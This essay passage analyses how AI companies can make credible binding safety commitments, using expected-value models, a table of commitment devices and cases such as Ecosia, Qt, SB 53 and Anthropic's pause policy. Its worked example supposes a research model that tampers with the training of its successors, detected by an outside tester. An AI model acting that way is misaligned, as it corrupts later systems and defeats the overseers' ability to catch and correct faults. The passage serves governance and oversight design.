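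Suppose a team of safety researchers would be worth 30 to an AI company, but they will join only if they believe it would stop work on a dangerous model. There is a 20% chance that the company will face this choice, and it would lose 50 by stopping. If it did face the choice, it would rather break a promise to stop. The researchers can foresee this, so they don't join. If the company can bind itself to stop, they do join, and its expected gain is 30 − 0.2 × 50 = 20.

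A company that only seems to have bound itself gains the full 30, at least until people find out. Anthropic's harshest critics accuse it of doing roughly this. Even if such a company never meant to mislead anyone, people will be less likely to believe its next promise.

| Device | How it works | Cost | How it fails | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | A named shareholder must approve certain changes | Later owners can't easily adapt | The named shareholder gives in | Ecosia's veto share |
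| Supermajority vote | More than a simple majority must agree | A minority can block improvements | Someone lowers the threshold | Delaware's former two-thirds rule |
| Contract that outsiders can enforce | Someone outside the company can sue or claim something valuable | Legal fees and less freedom | The company does the minimum required | KDE's agreement on Qt |
| Statute | A legislature binds every company of a certain kind | Bad rules are slow to correct | Legislators weaken it, or it covers only procedure | California's SB 53 |

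Ecosia is a search engine that spends its profits on planting trees. In 2018 its owners gave a foundation a veto over any sale of the company and gave up their right to take profits out of it. The protection now depends on the foundation, which has no financial reason to agree to a sale.

A supermajority rule offers little protection if the rule itself is easy to change. Until 2020, Delaware law required a public benefit corporation to get two-thirds of shareholders' votes before dropping its public purpose. The state then removed this requirement, so a simple majority is now enough unless the company's charter requires more. A company that wants the higher threshold should write it into its charter.

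Qt, a set of tools for building software, has had stronger protection than the programs of Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. In 1998 its owner made an agreement with KDE, a group of developers who depended on Qt. Under the agreement, if the owner goes 12 months without releasing a free version, a foundation can publish Qt under a license that lets anyone use it for almost anything. The agreement has survived several changes of owner. In 2021 the current owner began giving paying customers some updates up to a year before everyone else, which the agreement allows.

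California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and, as Amodei explains, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A developer that makes an important change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it may still weaken the framework. The law therefore makes it harder for a developer to weaken its framework secretly, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from openly dropping its promise to pause. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against a proposal to block state AI laws, but a later Congress could still override SB 53 with a federal law.

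### When the promise may be a mistake

A binding promise can also force a company to do the wrong thing. Suppose test results require a company to stop using a model, but there is a probability m that stopping would be a mistake, at a cost of K. If stopping is right, continuing would cause harm H. A company that is free to break its promise will do so whenever stopping is a mistake, but also with probability t when stopping is right, because it is tempted by the profits. Binding the company is better if

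mK < (1 − m)tH.

The left side is the expected loss from being forced to keep a bad promise, and the right side is the expected loss from giving in to temptation. If K is 60, H is 100 and the company would give in half the time, binding is better when m is below about 45%. If the company would give in only 10% of the time, binding is better only when m is below about 14%.

The pressure Karnofsky describes creates another danger. With m at 20% and t at 50%, a binding promise has an expected loss of 12 and a breakable one has an expected loss of 40. But suppose the binding promise makes stopping so hard on the staff that they explain away half of the results. In those cases the company continues and the expected harm is 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the binding promise's expected loss rises to 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 80 = 46, slightly more than the breakable promise's 40. A company can reduce this danger by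 having outsiders run the tests and decide what the results mean.

A company can also make a promise hard to weaken but easy to strengthen. Karnofsky objects to rules that make it "hard to change all policies for any reason." A board could instead let managers tighten a safety rule on their own but require outside consent to loosen it. If the tighter rule turned out to be a mistake, though, the company would still need that consent to undo it.

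### Choosing between easy and hard reversal

Companies should generally keep a decision easy to reverse if they expect to learn a lot and any harm would build up slowly. They should make it hard to reverse if the main danger is that they will later be tempted to undo it.

| Will the company learn much soon? | How would harm build up? | Will it face strong temptation? | What to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
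| Yes | Slowly | No | Easy reversal, with a staged rollout and an expiry date |
| Yes | Slowly | Yes | Easy changes to the method, but outside consent to weaken the goal |
| Yes | Quickly or permanently | No | Postpone the risky step |
| Yes | Quickly or permanently | Yes | Let managers stop at any time, but require outside consent to restart |
| No | Either | Yes | Hard reversal, through a charter, a contract or a statute |
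| No | Either | No | An ordinary board vote |

Google's weapons pledge probably belonged in the fifth row, since the main threat to it was the lure of valuable military contracts, but Google protected it with only a company policy. Anthropic's pause commitment belonged in the fourth row. Its lasting aim was to stop when the company could not control the danger, but Anthropic had tied that aim to detailed requirements that it would inevitably revise. It could have made the aim hard to drop while keeping the requirements easy to change.

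Suppose an AI company plans to let a new model do much of its research. An outside tester will check whether the model tampers with the training of its successors, and the company is considering a promise to stop using the model for research if the tester finds tampering.

The tests are new, so the company will learn a lot within months. The harm could be permanent, because later models might pass on the fault before anyone noticed it. The company will be strongly tempted to continue, because stopping would slow its research while its rivals carried on. The case therefore belongs in the fourth row.

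The company estimates that 30% of alarms will be false and that a false alarm will cost it $200 million over four weeks. Continuing after a true alarm would cause $2 billion of harm, and managers who were free to decide would continue after a quarter of true alarms. The expected loss per alarm is 0.3 × $200 million = $60 million if the promise to stop is binding and 0.7 × 0.25 × $2 billion = $350 million if managers can break it, so the company should make the promise binding.

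A director objects that rivals are using similar models and would cause 90% of the harm anyway. If the director is right, the company loses only $35 million with a breakable promise, and a binding one is no longer worthwhile. But if the tester can recheck an alarm within one week instead of four, a false alarm costs $50 million and the company loses only $15 million with a binding promise. The company can therefore make a binding promise worthwhile by paying for faster tests, even if its rivals make no promises.

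The contract could let the chief executive stop the model at any time but require the tester's consent to restart it. The two sides should renegotiate the list of tests every six months because models change quickly. If they can't agree on a new list, the old one should stay in force. Otherwise, the company could escape its promise by refusing to negotiate. The tester also needs a contract lasting several years and the right to publish its findings, so that the company can't respond to an unwelcome result by hiring someone else.
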